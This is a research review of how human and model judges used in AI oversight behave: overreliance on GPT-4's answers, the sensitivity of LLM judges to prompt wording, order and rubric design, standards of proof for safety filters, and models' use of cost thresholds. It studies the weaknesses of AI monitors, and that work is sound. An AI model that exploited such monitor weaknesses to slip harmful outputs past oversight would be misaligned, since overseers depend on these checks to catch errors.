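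The study's comparison group had only ten people, who received no AI help and were not assigned at random. They averaged 73 per cent, the same as people who had seen GPT-4's answers, but their scores varied much more. Two got about 90 and 88 per cent, better than all 106 people in the main study, while two others got 50 and 58 per cent. Showing judges the answer first may pull both good and bad judges towards the model's accuracy. If so, an organisation that can identify its best judges would do better not to show them the answer first.

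One common remedy, known as cognitive forcing, is to make people think before they accept a recommendation. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites research in which this reduced overreliance on AI more than explanations did. But the freelancers gave their own estimates before they saw GPT-4's answer, and they still became more confident in its mistakes. Guessing first may do little to protect someone who knows almost nothing about the subject.

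Showing judges the case for both answers is more promising. In an earlier experiment by the same team, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5 about four problems each, and half of them were first given its arguments for both options. Overall accuracy was 73 per cent with the arguments and 69 per cent without, and the arguments did not significantly increase people's improvement. When GPT-3.5's original answer was wrong, however, people given both arguments were right significantly more often. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. The result still matters for oversight, because a judge who always agrees with a fairly accurate model can score fairly well without catching any errors.

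### Did any experiment test the briefing itself?

Participants in the experiment with GPT-3.5 got an unusually thorough briefing, which took a median of 18 minutes. They learned that the assistant was right more often than wrong and sometimes made things up. To practise estimating probabilities, they imagined drawing a ball from a bag with eight marked A and two marked B. They also answered comprehension questions during the briefing, and the researchers replaced anyone who got more than three wrong.

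The briefing suggested ways to question the assistant, such as resetting the conversation and asking again to see whether it contradicted itself. The briefing gave the example of someone who trusted the assistant less after it changed its answer. Many participants did something similar. In 72 conversations, people reached the right answer even though GPT-3.5's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they had drawn out contradictions, pieced the answer together from several questions, or both.

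The examples in the briefing may have encouraged this, but everyone received the same ones. Annotation guidelines, the written instructions for people who label data, could steer raters in the same way. A rater who copies this example will become suspicious of an inconsistent model but may trust one that is consistently wrong.

Most comparisons in these studies cannot separate the effect of the wording from other changes:

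| Comparison | What differed | Did it isolate the wording? |
|---|---|---|
| Michael: debate and consultancy | Number of experts and the coaching for each format | No |
| Carro: debate and consultancy | Format and average hourly pay | No |
| Recchia, GPT-3.5: one or both sides | Opposing arguments and a warning about them | No |
| Recchia, GPT-3.5: bonus | Whether the briefing mentioned money | Yes |
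| Recchia, GPT-4: research questions | An extra list of questions | No |
| Recchia, GPT-4: first and second wave | Instructions, pay and participants | No |

Only the bonus comparison randomly varied a passage of the briefing and kept everything else the same. All participants could earn an extra £6 if an AI that imitated their questioning became at least ten percentage points more accurate, but only half knew about the bonus. Knowing about it made no significant difference. The bonus was small, uncertain and dependent on something that would happen weeks later, so the result provides little evidence about paying judges for correct answers.

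People who could read both sides' arguments received an extra instruction that at least one argument had to be flawed, that both might be, and that a flaw in one did not prove the other right. A comprehension question tested the last point. The arguments, the instruction or both could have helped these people catch GPT-3.5's mistakes.

The freelancers took part in two waves. In the first, those with the list of research questions scored 72 per cent and those without it scored 74, a statistically significant difference. In the second, the two groups did about equally well. Between the waves, the researchers stopped telling people to spend any leftover time checking the AI's claims and began paying $15 for each correct answer. The second wave was also smaller, so the difference could have disappeared because of the wording, the money, the participants or chance. Freelancers without the list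 scored 74 per cent in both waves, so there is no sign that either change made them more accurate.

None of these studies compared guidelines with different examples, or judges who received feedback with judges who did not. Research on model judges suggests that such details could matter. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with consultancy for one pair of models under two sets of prompts. Debate improved the judge's score by 14.0 percentage points with the main set, but by only 7.3 with a simpler one. If human judges are similarly sensitive, a different briefing could change the ten-point advantage that Michael and colleagues found for debate.

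## How much do a model judge's verdicts depend on the wording of its instructions?

Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning changes some of a model judge's verdicts. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges. A new wording lowered agreement by 3 to 6 percentage points when there were two possible answers, and by 18 percentage points when judges used a five-point scale. More detailed instructions can make verdicts more consistent, but a consistent judge may still overlook differences that should change its verdict.

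### How can researchers separate wording from chance?

A language model may give different answers to the same prompt because its output is usually partly random. If a model judge's verdict changes after someone rewords the prompt, the new wording may not be the cause. Researchers can check for this by running the original prompt twice. This would not work well with jurors, who would remember their first answer.

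Suppose a judge assesses 100 answers twice with the same prompt and reaches the same verdict on 95 of them. With a reworded prompt, only 85 verdicts match the originals. About five of the 15 changes would have happened anyway, so the rewording reduced agreement by ten percentage points.

A judge can look much more sensitive to wording than it is unless its verdicts are also compared across repeated runs with the same instructions. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports tests of judges that decide whether something is safe under a written policy. GPT-5.4-mini changed 7 to 9 per cent of its verdicts when the researchers reworded the policy without changing its meaning, but it also changed 6.8 per cent when the policy stayed the same. The overall difference of 1.1 points was not significant.

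Subtracting the judge's own inconsistency can also hide an effect. For example, one judge might answer 100 yes-or-no questions the same way every time, until a new wording switches 20 answers from yes to no. Another might say yes to each question 60 per cent of the time with the old wording and 40 per cent with the new one. Both judges then say yes about 20 fewer times. But when the wording changes, the first judge's agreement with its earlier answers falls from 100 to 80 per cent, while the second's falls only from 52 to 48 per cent.

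Bellibatlu and colleagues disregard results from any judge that agrees with itself less than 90 per cent of the time on a task. In one set-up, DeepSeek V4 Flash gave a summary the same score 63.0 per cent of the time when the prompt was identical and 62.8 per cent when it was reworded. Rewording made little difference, but the judge was unstable even with an identical prompt.

### How often does a new wording change the verdict?

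*JudgeSense* contains 880 items that people had already labelled. Each judge saw every item twice with each of two differently worded instructions. One instruction asked, "Is this statement factually correct?" and another asked whether the statement was accurate. The statement and the possible answers stayed the same.

| Task | Items | Possible answers | Average agreement lost |
|---|---|---|---|
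| Is the statement correct? | 250 | Yes or no | 5.7 points |
| How coherent is the summary? | 250 | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Which passage answers the query better? | 250 | A or B | 3.4 points |
| Which response is better? | 130 | A or B | 4.5 points |

The researchers treated a loss of less than two points as too small to matter in practice. Models from the same developer tend to behave alike, so the 25 judges provide less evidence than 25 unrelated ones would. When the researchers allowed for this, only the losses on correctness and coherence were clearly above two points.

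Much of the large loss on coherence comes from the five-point scale, which gives a judge more ways to be inconsistent. Most of the disagreements were only one point apart, and grouping the scores into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3) reduced the loss to 7.4 points. Grouping scores afterwards is not the same as asking for a pass or fail, but small shifts in the score should matter less to someone who needs only a pass or fail.

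Among judges consistent enough to measure, the loss on coherence also ranged from 6.2 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 33.2 for Llama 3 8B. Larger Qwen3 models were not reliably more stable than smaller ones. None of the judges were OpenAI models, and nearly all ran on the setting that minimises randomness.

All these figures assume that the two wordings ask for the same thing. Bellibatlu and colleagues checked mechanically that each pair allowed the same answers and did not reverse the question, but nobody independently confirmed that the meanings matched. An earlier version of the benchmark, which they withdrew, contained such a reversal. One instruction swapped the meanings of yes and no, which inflated disagreement for every judge.

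In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare pairs of good answers to 29 questions. Each judge compared each pair 50 times. On average, 13.6 per cent of a judge's verdicts differed from its majority verdict on the same question. The order of the two answers varied at random, which may explain some of these differences.

Yagubyan then tried a second prompt on ten of the questions, running each prompt 20 times. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question. Chance probably explains only about one of these changes, since Yagubyan estimates that the majority of 20 runs matches the majority of 50 about 97 per cent of the time. But the sample is so small that the true rate of change could be between roughly 10 and 50 per cent. The second prompt also added step-by-step instructions, so the two prompts differed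 in more than wording.

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Not ready for the bench*, asked 15 models whether an insurance policy covered the loss in each of 138 scenarios, and worded each question nine ways. A model reached the same conclusion under all nine wordings in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario.

Some of the nine wordings were much harder than others. In one, the model had to state whether it disagreed that the policyholder was not covered, a double negative like those that confuse jurors. A model that answers yes to everything will contradict itself on such questions, and six of the models gave the same answer to the basic question in at least 127 of the 138 scenarios. GPT-4 did better, reaching the same conclusion with at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 scenarios. None of the models was a reasoning model, so the result is weak evidence about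 current ones.

These experiments do not show which wording is best. Plain-language rewrites usually help jurors understand an instruction, but to show a similar benefit for model judges, an experiment would need to compare their verdicts with known correct ones. Agreement between verdicts under two wordings is not enough, because a judge can make the same mistake with both.

### Do detailed or strict instructions make a better judge?

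Detailed instructions might make a judge more consistent by leaving less to interpretation. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this with a method from educational testing that can estimate each student's ability separately from each question's difficulty. Here, the outputs take the place of the students, and different versions of the judge's prompt take the place of the questions. The method estimates the hidden quality of each output and, for each version of the prompt, how good an output has to be to reach each score and how sharply the scores separate better outputs from worse ones.

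The researchers compared each original prompt with versions that had typing errors, extra line breaks or a few synonyms. They then calculated two measures:

- **Prompt consistency:** Outputs with the same score should have similar estimated quality. The researchers measured how much the spread in quality within each score changed from one version of the prompt to another. Lower numbers are better.
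- **Marginal reliability:** This is the share of variation in estimated quality that comes from differences between outputs rather than uncertainty in the estimates. A value of 0.7 means 70 per cent.

In one experiment, more detailed instructions made many model judges less sensitive to trivial changes in the prompt, but hardly better at telling one reply from another. Seven judges rated conversational replies on five criteria, such as naturalness and coherence. With the detailed instructions, GPT-4o's average prompt consistency score improved from 0.23 to 0.12 (lower is better), but Llama 4 Scout's barely changed. Average marginal reliability across all seven judges was 0.71 with or without the extra detail.

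Also asking for step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects. It made some judges more consistent, but GPT-4o-mini's prompt consistency worsened from 0.15 to 0.33. Changing the scale had a clearer effect on reliability. For the three criteria originally scored on a three-point scale, using five points raised marginal reliability to at least 0.90 for every judge, and using seven brought no consistent further gain. The *JudgeSense* results suggest that a finer scale may have a drawback, because small shifts in judgment are more likely to change the score.

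A judge can score well on marginal reliability without being accurate, for example by always preferring longer replies. The score also depends on the replies being judged, because a mixture of excellent and terrible replies is easier to separate than a set of similar ones.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows this problem with a related statistic. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked short science answers against ten-point checklists and got 4.7 per cent of the individual decisions wrong. Its marks had a reliability of 0.52, but error-free marks had the same reliability, so the low figure was due to the answers rather than the judge. This is a reason not to treat 0.71 as a measure of a judge's ability. The problem is less serious for Choi and colleagues' comparison of basic and detailed instructions, because the judges rated the same replies with both.

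Another option is to make the instructions stricter. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, gave five judges pairs of answers with three different rubrics, or scoring instructions:

| Rubric | What the judge had to do |
|---|---|
| Standard | Choose the better or correct answer |
| Strict | Reject an answer with any material error of fact or in following instructions |
| Evidence-first | Check the facts and compliance with instructions "internally", then choose |

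The strict rubric gives a clear result when only one answer contains a material error, such as a ten-character password when the task was to create one with eight. If both answers contain a material error, both should lose under this rubric, but the judge still has to choose one. The judges could output only a single letter, so they had no room to write out the checks required by the evidence-first rubric.

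Ba and colleagues used the three rubrics to find unreliable verdicts and did not report each rubric's accuracy separately. They counted it as a warning sign if a judge's preference changed with the rubric or the order of the answers, and combined this with two other signs, both based on how uncertain the judges were and how well they agreed. On LLMBar, a test of instruction-following, the majority verdict was wrong for 37 per cent of all items, but for only 24 per cent of the half that their method rated safest. Changing the rubric may therefore help to identify cases for human review, but the result does not show how much the rubrics contributed or whether developers should prefer a strict one.

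### Does the order of a prompt matter?

Reordering a judge's prompt can change its verdicts even when the content stays the same. In the experiments on safety policies, the researchers moved exceptions from the rules they qualified to a separate section at the start. This changed up to 9.1 per cent of verdicts beyond the judge's usual inconsistency. An exception may be harder to apply when it is far from its rule, but the experiment does not establish why the verdicts changed.

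*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that judges using a scoring scale tend to favour scores in particular positions on the list of options, whatever those scores mean. When a prompt asks for scores on several criteria at once, the order of the criteria also affects the results. Shuffling the options a few times and combining the results reduced the error for most models.

A model judge's verdict on one rubric item can change depending on which other items it assesses at the same time, according to *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026). Adding a politeness criterion to existing instructions may therefore also change the scores for accuracy.

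No study appears to have directly tested whether instructions to a model judge work better before or after the evidence, which is the question courts have studied most. The position of the query did vary among the *JudgeSense* prompts, from 9 per cent of the way through one instruction on relevance to 46 per cent of the way through another. But the wording differed too, and each item appeared with only one pair of instructions, so the results cannot isolate the effect of position.

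The results for jurors are a poor guide to where a model judge's criteria should go, because they depend partly on what jurors remember, whereas a model has the whole prompt available when it gives its verdict. The order could still matter, but a developer would have to test it on the judge in question, preferably by comparing prompts with the criteria before the material to be judged, after it, and in both places.

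### Can a consistent judge miss what matters?

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measure two properties of a judge. Invariance is how often a verdict stays the same after an edit that should not affect it. Responsiveness, which they call construct sensitivity, is how often the verdict changes after an edit that should change it. They measure both because a judge that approves everything scores 1 for invariance but 0 for responsiveness, while a judge that reverses its verdict after every edit scores 0 for invariance and 1 for responsiveness.

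The researchers tested seven judges on whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. If a study shows that a method may improve performance in one river basin, for example, saying that it may do so in all basins widens the claim's scope, while saying that it substantially and consistently improves performance in the original basin only makes the claim stronger. Three people read each original sentence and its edited version, without knowing which was which, and decided whether one claimed more than the evidence supported. The researchers kept only the edits that had the intended effect according to a majority.

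Each judge gave a graded score, which the researchers converted into a verdict using a cut-off. They set each judge's cut-off so that at least 90 per cent of its verdicts stayed the same after harmless edits. With these cut-offs, the judges kept the same verdict after 94.5 per cent of harmless edits on average (an invariance of 0.945), but changed it after only about a third of the changes that mattered (a responsiveness of 0.319).

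| Edit | Should the verdict change? | How often it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Different formatting | No | 2.9% |
| More or less formal language | No | 5.3% |
| Different order of clauses | No | 8.4% |
| Stronger quantifier, such as "all" for "some" | Yes | 44.5% |
| Condition removed | Yes | 37.9% |
| Intensifier added | Yes | 23.5% |
| Hedge removed, such as "may" | Yes | 21.0% |

Every judge was more responsive to a wider claim than to a stronger one, though for one the difference was negligible. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most responsive overall, at 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout was the least, at 0.093. These are mostly small or inexpensive models, and more capable ones may do better. The cut-off could also hide some of a judge's response, because a score can fall without crossing it. A different cut-off would have made the judges more responsive, but their verdicts would also have changed more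 often after harmless edits.

People in the study could not agree on whether two types of supposedly harmless edit, both of which made a sentence longer, were harmless. Some of the early padding used phrases such as "as is well known", which sounds like filler but adds a claim about the evidence. The researchers excluded both types. Someone rewriting a judge's instructions could easily change the meaning in the same way while assuming it has stayed the same.

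Chen and colleagues varied the claims rather than the instructions, so their results do not show whether better instructions would make judges more responsive. A prompt that told the judge to look for missing hedges might help. The results do show that choosing a prompt only for its consistent verdicts is risky, because the most consistent prompt could be the one that makes the judge least likely to notice a problem.

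### Do model judges apply the criteria they receive?

Model judges sometimes replace the stated criterion with their own. Chehbouni and colleagues cite experiments in which judges confused qualities such as fluency and relevance. A fluency score may therefore partly reflect whether a summary covers the right material, even if the prompt asks only about grammar and style. They also cite Feuer and colleagues, who found that judges give some criteria more weight than others without being told to.

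A more direct test would be to reverse the criterion and see whether the verdict reverses too, although a judge might treat such an odd instruction as a mistake. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines the related problem of whether a rubric's text contains clues to the verdict regardless of the response. A judge that relied on such clues could give the expected verdict without applying the criterion.

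In other cases the instructions leave the judge to decide. Suppose a rubric's criteria are safety and concision, and one answer is safer while the other is shorter. If the rubric does not rank the two criteria, either answer could win. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) describes how judges settle such conflicts without showing that they have done so. Even a verdict that matches a human's may not follow from the rubric. Better reasoning cannot solve the problem, because the rubric does not contain the ranking the judge needs. The paper's test rule requires the judge to defer when the criteria conflict.

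This resembles the omission errors in Arizona, where jurors filled gaps in their instructions with their own ideas about insurance and legal fees. Jurors who argue about a gap have a chance to notice it. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) raises the concern that a model's quick answer removes this chance. When researchers label difficult cases themselves, their disagreements often lead them to improve the definitions. A model that has to return a label applies one interpretation, and the label looks as if it followed directly from the rubric.

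One way to test whether a judge applies a criterion is to give it pairs of outputs that differ only in the quality the criterion covers, and check whether its verdicts change in the right direction. This is more informative than asking the judge to explain the rule, because even jurors who can restate an instruction from memory may fail to apply it, and a model can copy the instruction from its prompt. The judge should also assess the same pairs without the criterion, as Severance and Loftus did when they tested students who had heard no instructions. If the verdicts are the same either way, the judge may already have been using the criterion, or it may be ignoring the instruction. Reversing the criterion can help to distinguish the two.

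## Can an instruction fix how much proof is required?

An instruction can state a standard of proof precisely, but jurors and models may still apply a different one. In experiments, numerical standards have changed mock jurors' verdicts more predictably than the usual legal phrases, but courts refuse to put a number on reasonable doubt. Some current models closely follow instructions about how bad each kind of error is.

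### Where does a standard of proof come from?

Ross (2024), in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, describes a standard of proof as a balance between two mistakes, convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one. Demanding stronger evidence protects innocent people but lets more guilty people go, so the right standard depends on how bad each mistake is.

Suppose someone has to accept or reject a claim that is true with probability p. Wrongly accepting it costs C1, and wrongly rejecting it costs C2. Accepting the claim is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C1. Rejecting it has an expected cost of p × C2. Accepting is cheaper when (1 − p) × C1 is less than p × C2, which rearranges to:

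p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

Only the ratio of the costs matters, so costs of 10 and 1 give the same threshold as costs of 1,000 and 100.

If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a criminal court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 0.91. Suppose the evidence makes guilt 80 per cent likely. Convicting then has an expected harm of 0.2 × 10 = 2, while acquitting has an expected harm of 0.8, so the court should acquit even though the defendant is probably guilty. At 95 per cent, the expected harm is 0.5 for convicting and 0.95 for acquitting, so the court should convict. In a civil case the two mistakes are usually about equally bad, which gives a threshold of 0.5 and matches "more likely than not".

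The ratio of ten comes from the eighteenth-century judge William Blackstone, who thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. The formula does not determine this ratio. Someone who worries about releasing dangerous people might choose three, which gives a threshold of 0.75, while someone who doubts that punishment does much good might choose a hundred, which gives 0.99. Setting a threshold in an instruction therefore means judging how bad a wrongful conviction is compared with a wrongful acquittal.

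A threshold of 0.91 applies to the weakest case that still leads to a conviction. If the jurors' probabilities are accurate, most convictions will rest on stronger evidence, so fewer than nine per cent of convicted people will be innocent.

The same calculation works for an overseer deciding whether an AI system's output is safe. If passing a harmful output is 20 times as bad as blocking a sound one, the overseer should pass an output only if the probability that it is safe is above 20/21, or about 0.95. The overseer should therefore block an output with a 10 per cent chance of being harmful, even though it is probably safe.

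### Which claim should carry the burden in oversight?

*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) describes a safety filter that blocks an input when it is probably harmful and also when the filter is uncertain. In legal terms, "safe" carries the burden of proof. A briefing could instead put the burden on "harmful", so that the overseer passes anything whose harmfulness nobody has proved. With a standard of 0.95 in both cases, the same evidence can lead to opposite results:

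| Probability that the output is safe | "Safe" carries the burden | "Harmful" carries the burden |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | Pass | Pass |
| 0.80 | Block | Pass |
| 0.30 | Block | Pass |
| 0.03 | Block | Block |

If the standard of proof is 0.95, the outcome depends on who has the burden whenever the probability of the claim is between 0.05 and 0.95. Under the civil standard of 0.5, it depends on the burden only when the probability is exactly 0.5. The choice of who has the burden therefore matters most when the standard is high.

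Borrowing a familiar phrase from a demanding legal standard can easily make an instruction sound cautious while setting the wrong threshold. Suppose a briefing tells overseers to block an output only if it is harmful beyond a reasonable doubt. If overseers read that as a probability of 0.95, they will act as though blocking a sound output were about 20 times as bad as passing a harmful one, which reverses the costs in the example above.

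A briefing can keep the question "Is this harmful?" and still protect against harm by lowering the threshold for blocking to a probability of about 0.05. The rule "block if there is at least a 5 per cent chance of harm" is mathematically the same as "pass only if you are more than 95 per cent sure it is safe". People may apply the two wordings differently, so a developer should test both on the same outputs.

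### Is proof really a probability?

Some legal scholars reject the idea that jurors should compare a probability with a threshold. According to relative plausibility theory, which Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo developed, jurors compare the two sides' explanations. They ask which is simpler, more coherent and better at accounting for the evidence, and whether it is better by enough to meet the standard of proof.

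Lazic (2026), in *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism*, replies that the theory describes the task of comparing explanations, while probability provides a way to do it consistently. The reply relies on a result that Richard Cox published in 1946, which says that a numerical measure of plausibility must follow the rules of probability if it meets a few conditions, such as giving the same answer whatever order someone considers the evidence in. Comparing two explanations then means calculating their odds, by multiplying the odds before the evidence by how much more likely the evidence is under one explanation than under the other.

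This shows that jurors can compare explanations and still use probability, but it does not turn a comparison into a threshold of 0.91. Lazic allows for both sides' explanations to be wrong. Suppose the prosecution's account has a probability of 0.50, the defence's has 0.05, and other accounts in which the defendant is innocent have a combined probability of 0.45. The prosecution's account is ten times as likely as the defence's, yet the defendant is as likely to be innocent as guilty. A judge in an AI debate has the same problem if both debaters could be wrong, because one answer can be much more likely than the other and still be unlikely.

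An instruction about the threshold also leaves open what odds the overseer should start from. Suppose an overseer should pass an output only if the probability that it is safe is at least 0.95. One output in 100 is harmful, and the overseer notices something four times as likely to appear in a harmful output as in a safe one. An overseer who starts from the base rate, odds of 99 to 1 that the output is safe, ends at about 25 to 1, a probability of 0.96, and passes it. An overseer who starts from even odds, which Lazic considers appropriate in many legal cases, ends at 1 to 4 on the same evidence, a probability of 0.20, and blocks it.

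Using the background rate raises another problem, which philosophers call the proof paradox. In L. Jonathan Cohen's example, 1,000 people watch a rodeo and only 499 paid. Any one spectator is slightly more likely than not to have got in without paying, but few people think the organisers should win a case against a randomly chosen spectator on that evidence alone. Courts seem to want evidence about the particular person as well as a high enough probability.

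An overseer could face the paradox if it passed every output unread because 96 per cent are safe, which would meet a threshold of 0.95. But the formula only compares accepting with rejecting, and an overseer can also look for more evidence. With the figures used above, passing an output unread has an expected loss of 0.04 × 20 = 0.8, nearly as much as the loss from blocking a sound one. Reading it first is worthwhile if reading takes little time and would catch much of the harm.

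### Does the wording of a standard change jurors' verdicts?

In 1985, Kagehiro and Stanton gave mock jurors one of three legal standards, from the ordinary civil one to proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and defined it either in legal language or as a percentage (51, 71 or 91). When the standard was a percentage, jurors found for the plaintiff less often as it rose, as they should. The legal definitions did not have this effect. Jurors may know that "beyond a reasonable doubt" is meant to be demanding and still not require much more evidence than they would under another standard.

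Some verbal definitions of reasonable doubt work better than others. In 1996, Horowitz and Kirkpatrick compared several in a mock murder trial with either weak or strong evidence. Juries told they had to be "firmly convinced" of guilt set the highest standard of proof, and their verdicts best reflected the strength of the evidence.

Adding a sentence can also undo a standard that the judge has already stated. Some American judges end the instruction on reasonable doubt by telling jurors to search for the truth rather than for doubt. Cicchini and White (2016) found that mock jurors who read this addition convicted nearly twice as often as those who read the instruction without it, and about as often as those who received no instruction on the standard. In a follow-up experiment, the addition also made people more likely to believe that they could convict despite a reasonable doubt.

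One explanation is that searching for the truth sounds like choosing the more likely story, which implies a threshold of 0.5. Participants read short case summaries and did not deliberate, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a real trial. But briefings for overseers often contain similar language. Telling a judge to find the correct answer is reasonable when both mistakes are equally bad, as in many debate experiments. If passing a harmful output is much worse than blocking a sound one, the same instruction could weaken the standard.

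The names of the verdicts and the timing of the instruction can both affect how often jurors convict. *Rape Myths and Verdict Systems* (Curley, Lages and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment on a homicide trial in which mock jurors convicted less often when the choices were "proven" and "not proven" than when they were "guilty" and "not guilty". The word "proven" may lead jurors to focus on the prosecution's evidence, while "guilty" also leads them to judge the defendant morally. Kassin and Wrightsman's mock jurors convicted less often when they heard the standard of proof before the evidence.

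A wording that halves convictions may have raised jurors' thresholds to the right level or well beyond it. Horowitz and Kirkpatrick's design can help distinguish these possibilities because it varied the strength of the evidence. A good instruction had to produce acquittals in the weak case without preventing convictions in the strong one.

### Why do courts refuse to use numbers?

A Nevada judge tried to explain reasonable doubt with a scale from zero to ten and put it at about seven and a half. In *McCullough v. State* (1983), the Nevada Supreme Court rejected this because it considered reasonable doubt inherently qualitative and thought a number might lower the prosecution's burden and confuse jurors. Rane (2024) discusses the case in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*.

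The worry about lowering the burden was justified in this case. A threshold of 0.75 treats convicting an innocent person as only three times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. But the problem was the number the judge chose, not the use of a number. If the judge had used only words, some jurors might have applied the same threshold and nobody would have known. Stating a number makes a standard easier to criticise, which is inconvenient for a trial judge but useful to anyone trying to find out whether the standard is right.

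A stated number would also commit a court to convicting some people despite a known chance that they are innocent. Verbal standards carry the same risk but make it less obvious. Jurors may not be able to tell whether they are 85 or 95 per cent sure, in which case a numerical threshold would only look precise.

Developers who write briefings do not have to defend their wording before an appeal court, so they can state the required level of proof as a number. But overseers still have difficulty judging their own confidence. The judges in Michael and colleagues' study were overconfident. If a rule had accepted their answers in human debates whenever they reported at least 95 per cent confidence, about 12 in every 100 accepted answers would have been wrong, although the threshold was meant to allow at most five.

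### Do models follow a stated standard?

A model that rejects most claims may be applying a high standard of proof, or it may rate the evidence as weak. To tell which, researchers need to know the probability the model assigns to each claim and whether it acts on the claim. No published experiment appears to have measured both for models judging AI output while varying the standard of proof in the briefing. The closest test concerns medical decisions.

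Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, gave language models 1,248 variations of patient descriptions that doctors had written. Each model estimated the probability that the patient needed emergency care in one prompt and decided what care to recommend in another. Some versions of the second prompt said, in ordinary language, how bad it was to miss an emergency compared with sending someone to hospital unnecessarily, with ratios from 100 to 1 through to 1 to 100. The researchers then estimated the probability above which each model tended to refer patients, and calculated the ratio between the two errors that this threshold implied.

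If an unnecessary referral is ten times as bad as a missed emergency, the model should refer a patient only when the probability of an emergency is above 0.91, the same threshold as in the criminal example. If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the threshold drops to 0.09.

The researchers tested six models at three levels of reasoning. GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratios closely at every level. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models did so when they could reason before answering, but without that reasoning they barely moved their thresholds when the ratios changed. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always moved their thresholds in the right direction but not far enough, especially at extreme ratios. A judge that adjusted too little in this way would accept weaker evidence than a strict briefing required.

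Stating the probability threshold directly had similar results to stating the costs. Someone writing a briefing can therefore state how bad each mistake is, which people may find easier to agree on than a percentage. When the prompt included neither, all the models leaned towards avoiding missed emergencies, but how strongly they did so varied between models and between levels of reasoning in the same model. Upgrading a model judge could therefore change how much proof it requires, even if nobody edits the briefing.

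The researchers compared each model's decisions with its own probabilities, so a model could follow the stated ratio exactly and still make too many mistakes if those probabilities were wrong. Most of the models ranked patients well by risk, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated, meaning that they did not match how often the events happened. Yamin and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold using cases that experts have already reviewed. For a safety filter, a developer would try different cut-offs on those cases, count each harmful output passed as 20 and each sound output blocked as 1, and keep the cut-off with the lowest total. This works as long as the model ranks outputs well and future outputs resemble the reviewed ones.

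Smaller models can fail at the calculation itself. A second paper by some of the same researchers, *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026), tested six models with up to 12 billion parameters. In one case, the model had to decide whether to support a student who had passed none of the first-year courses. Unnecessary support would cost 100 and failing to prevent a dropout would cost 1,000, so the model should have intervened if it put the chance of dropping out above 0.09. When the models answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just given. Reasoning step by step reduced this to between 5 and 8 per cent for three of the six.

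Stating the costs also shifted the probabilities these small models gave by the equivalent of 16 to 24 percentage points beyond normal random variation, although the evidence was the same. The costs should affect how much proof a judge requires but not its assessment of the evidence. One way to prevent this shift is to ask for the probability before mentioning the costs, then have ordinary software apply the threshold.

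Without reasoning or further training, the small models correctly identified which necessary costs, if any, were missing from the prompt in only 11 to 43 per cent of cases. Training on examples raised this to at least 85 per cent for every model. A model judge may likewise return a confident verdict when its briefing contains no standard of proof.

A simpler test is to check that a model's answers shift one way when one kind of mistake becomes more serious, and the opposite way when the other kind does. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) includes this test, with the caveat that passing it does not show that the model's threshold moves by the right amount. A judge that raised its threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 would pass, even if the briefing required 0.95.

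*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies the same idea to when a model should answer a question. It proposes stating a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. With a threshold of 0.9, a mistake loses nine points. At 90 per cent confidence, a model's expected gain from answering is 0.9 points and its expected loss is 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 points, so answering and abstaining have the same expected score. Above 90 per cent, it should answer.

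Whether models do this is less certain. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that GPT-4o abstained more often when it was less confident, even without a given threshold. But in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models did not abstain as they should have when the penalty for mistakes rose. Unlike the small models above, these models kept about the same stated confidence but failed to act on it.

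### Can a judge decline to take a side?

Linna and Linna (2025) note in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* that a judge cannot simply declare a case unclear. An overseer may have more freedom. If the briefing allows a verdict that favors neither side, such as "conflicting", the overseer can choose it and pass the item to someone else.

Model judges often fail to use this option. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) gave four models claims with evidence that people had collected, and asked whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a caution about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for a long time. The dataset labelled the evidence "conflicting", but an earlier panel of three models had answered "refuted"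 with an average confidence of 96 per cent.

The main prompt listed four situations that called for "conflicting", told the judge not to reduce such cases to "refuted" and gave three examples. Xu also tried a neutral prompt with only a brief description of each verdict. The table shows how often each judge took a side on the 150 claims labelled "conflicting":

| Judge | Detailed prompt | Neutral prompt |
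|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 64% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 63% |
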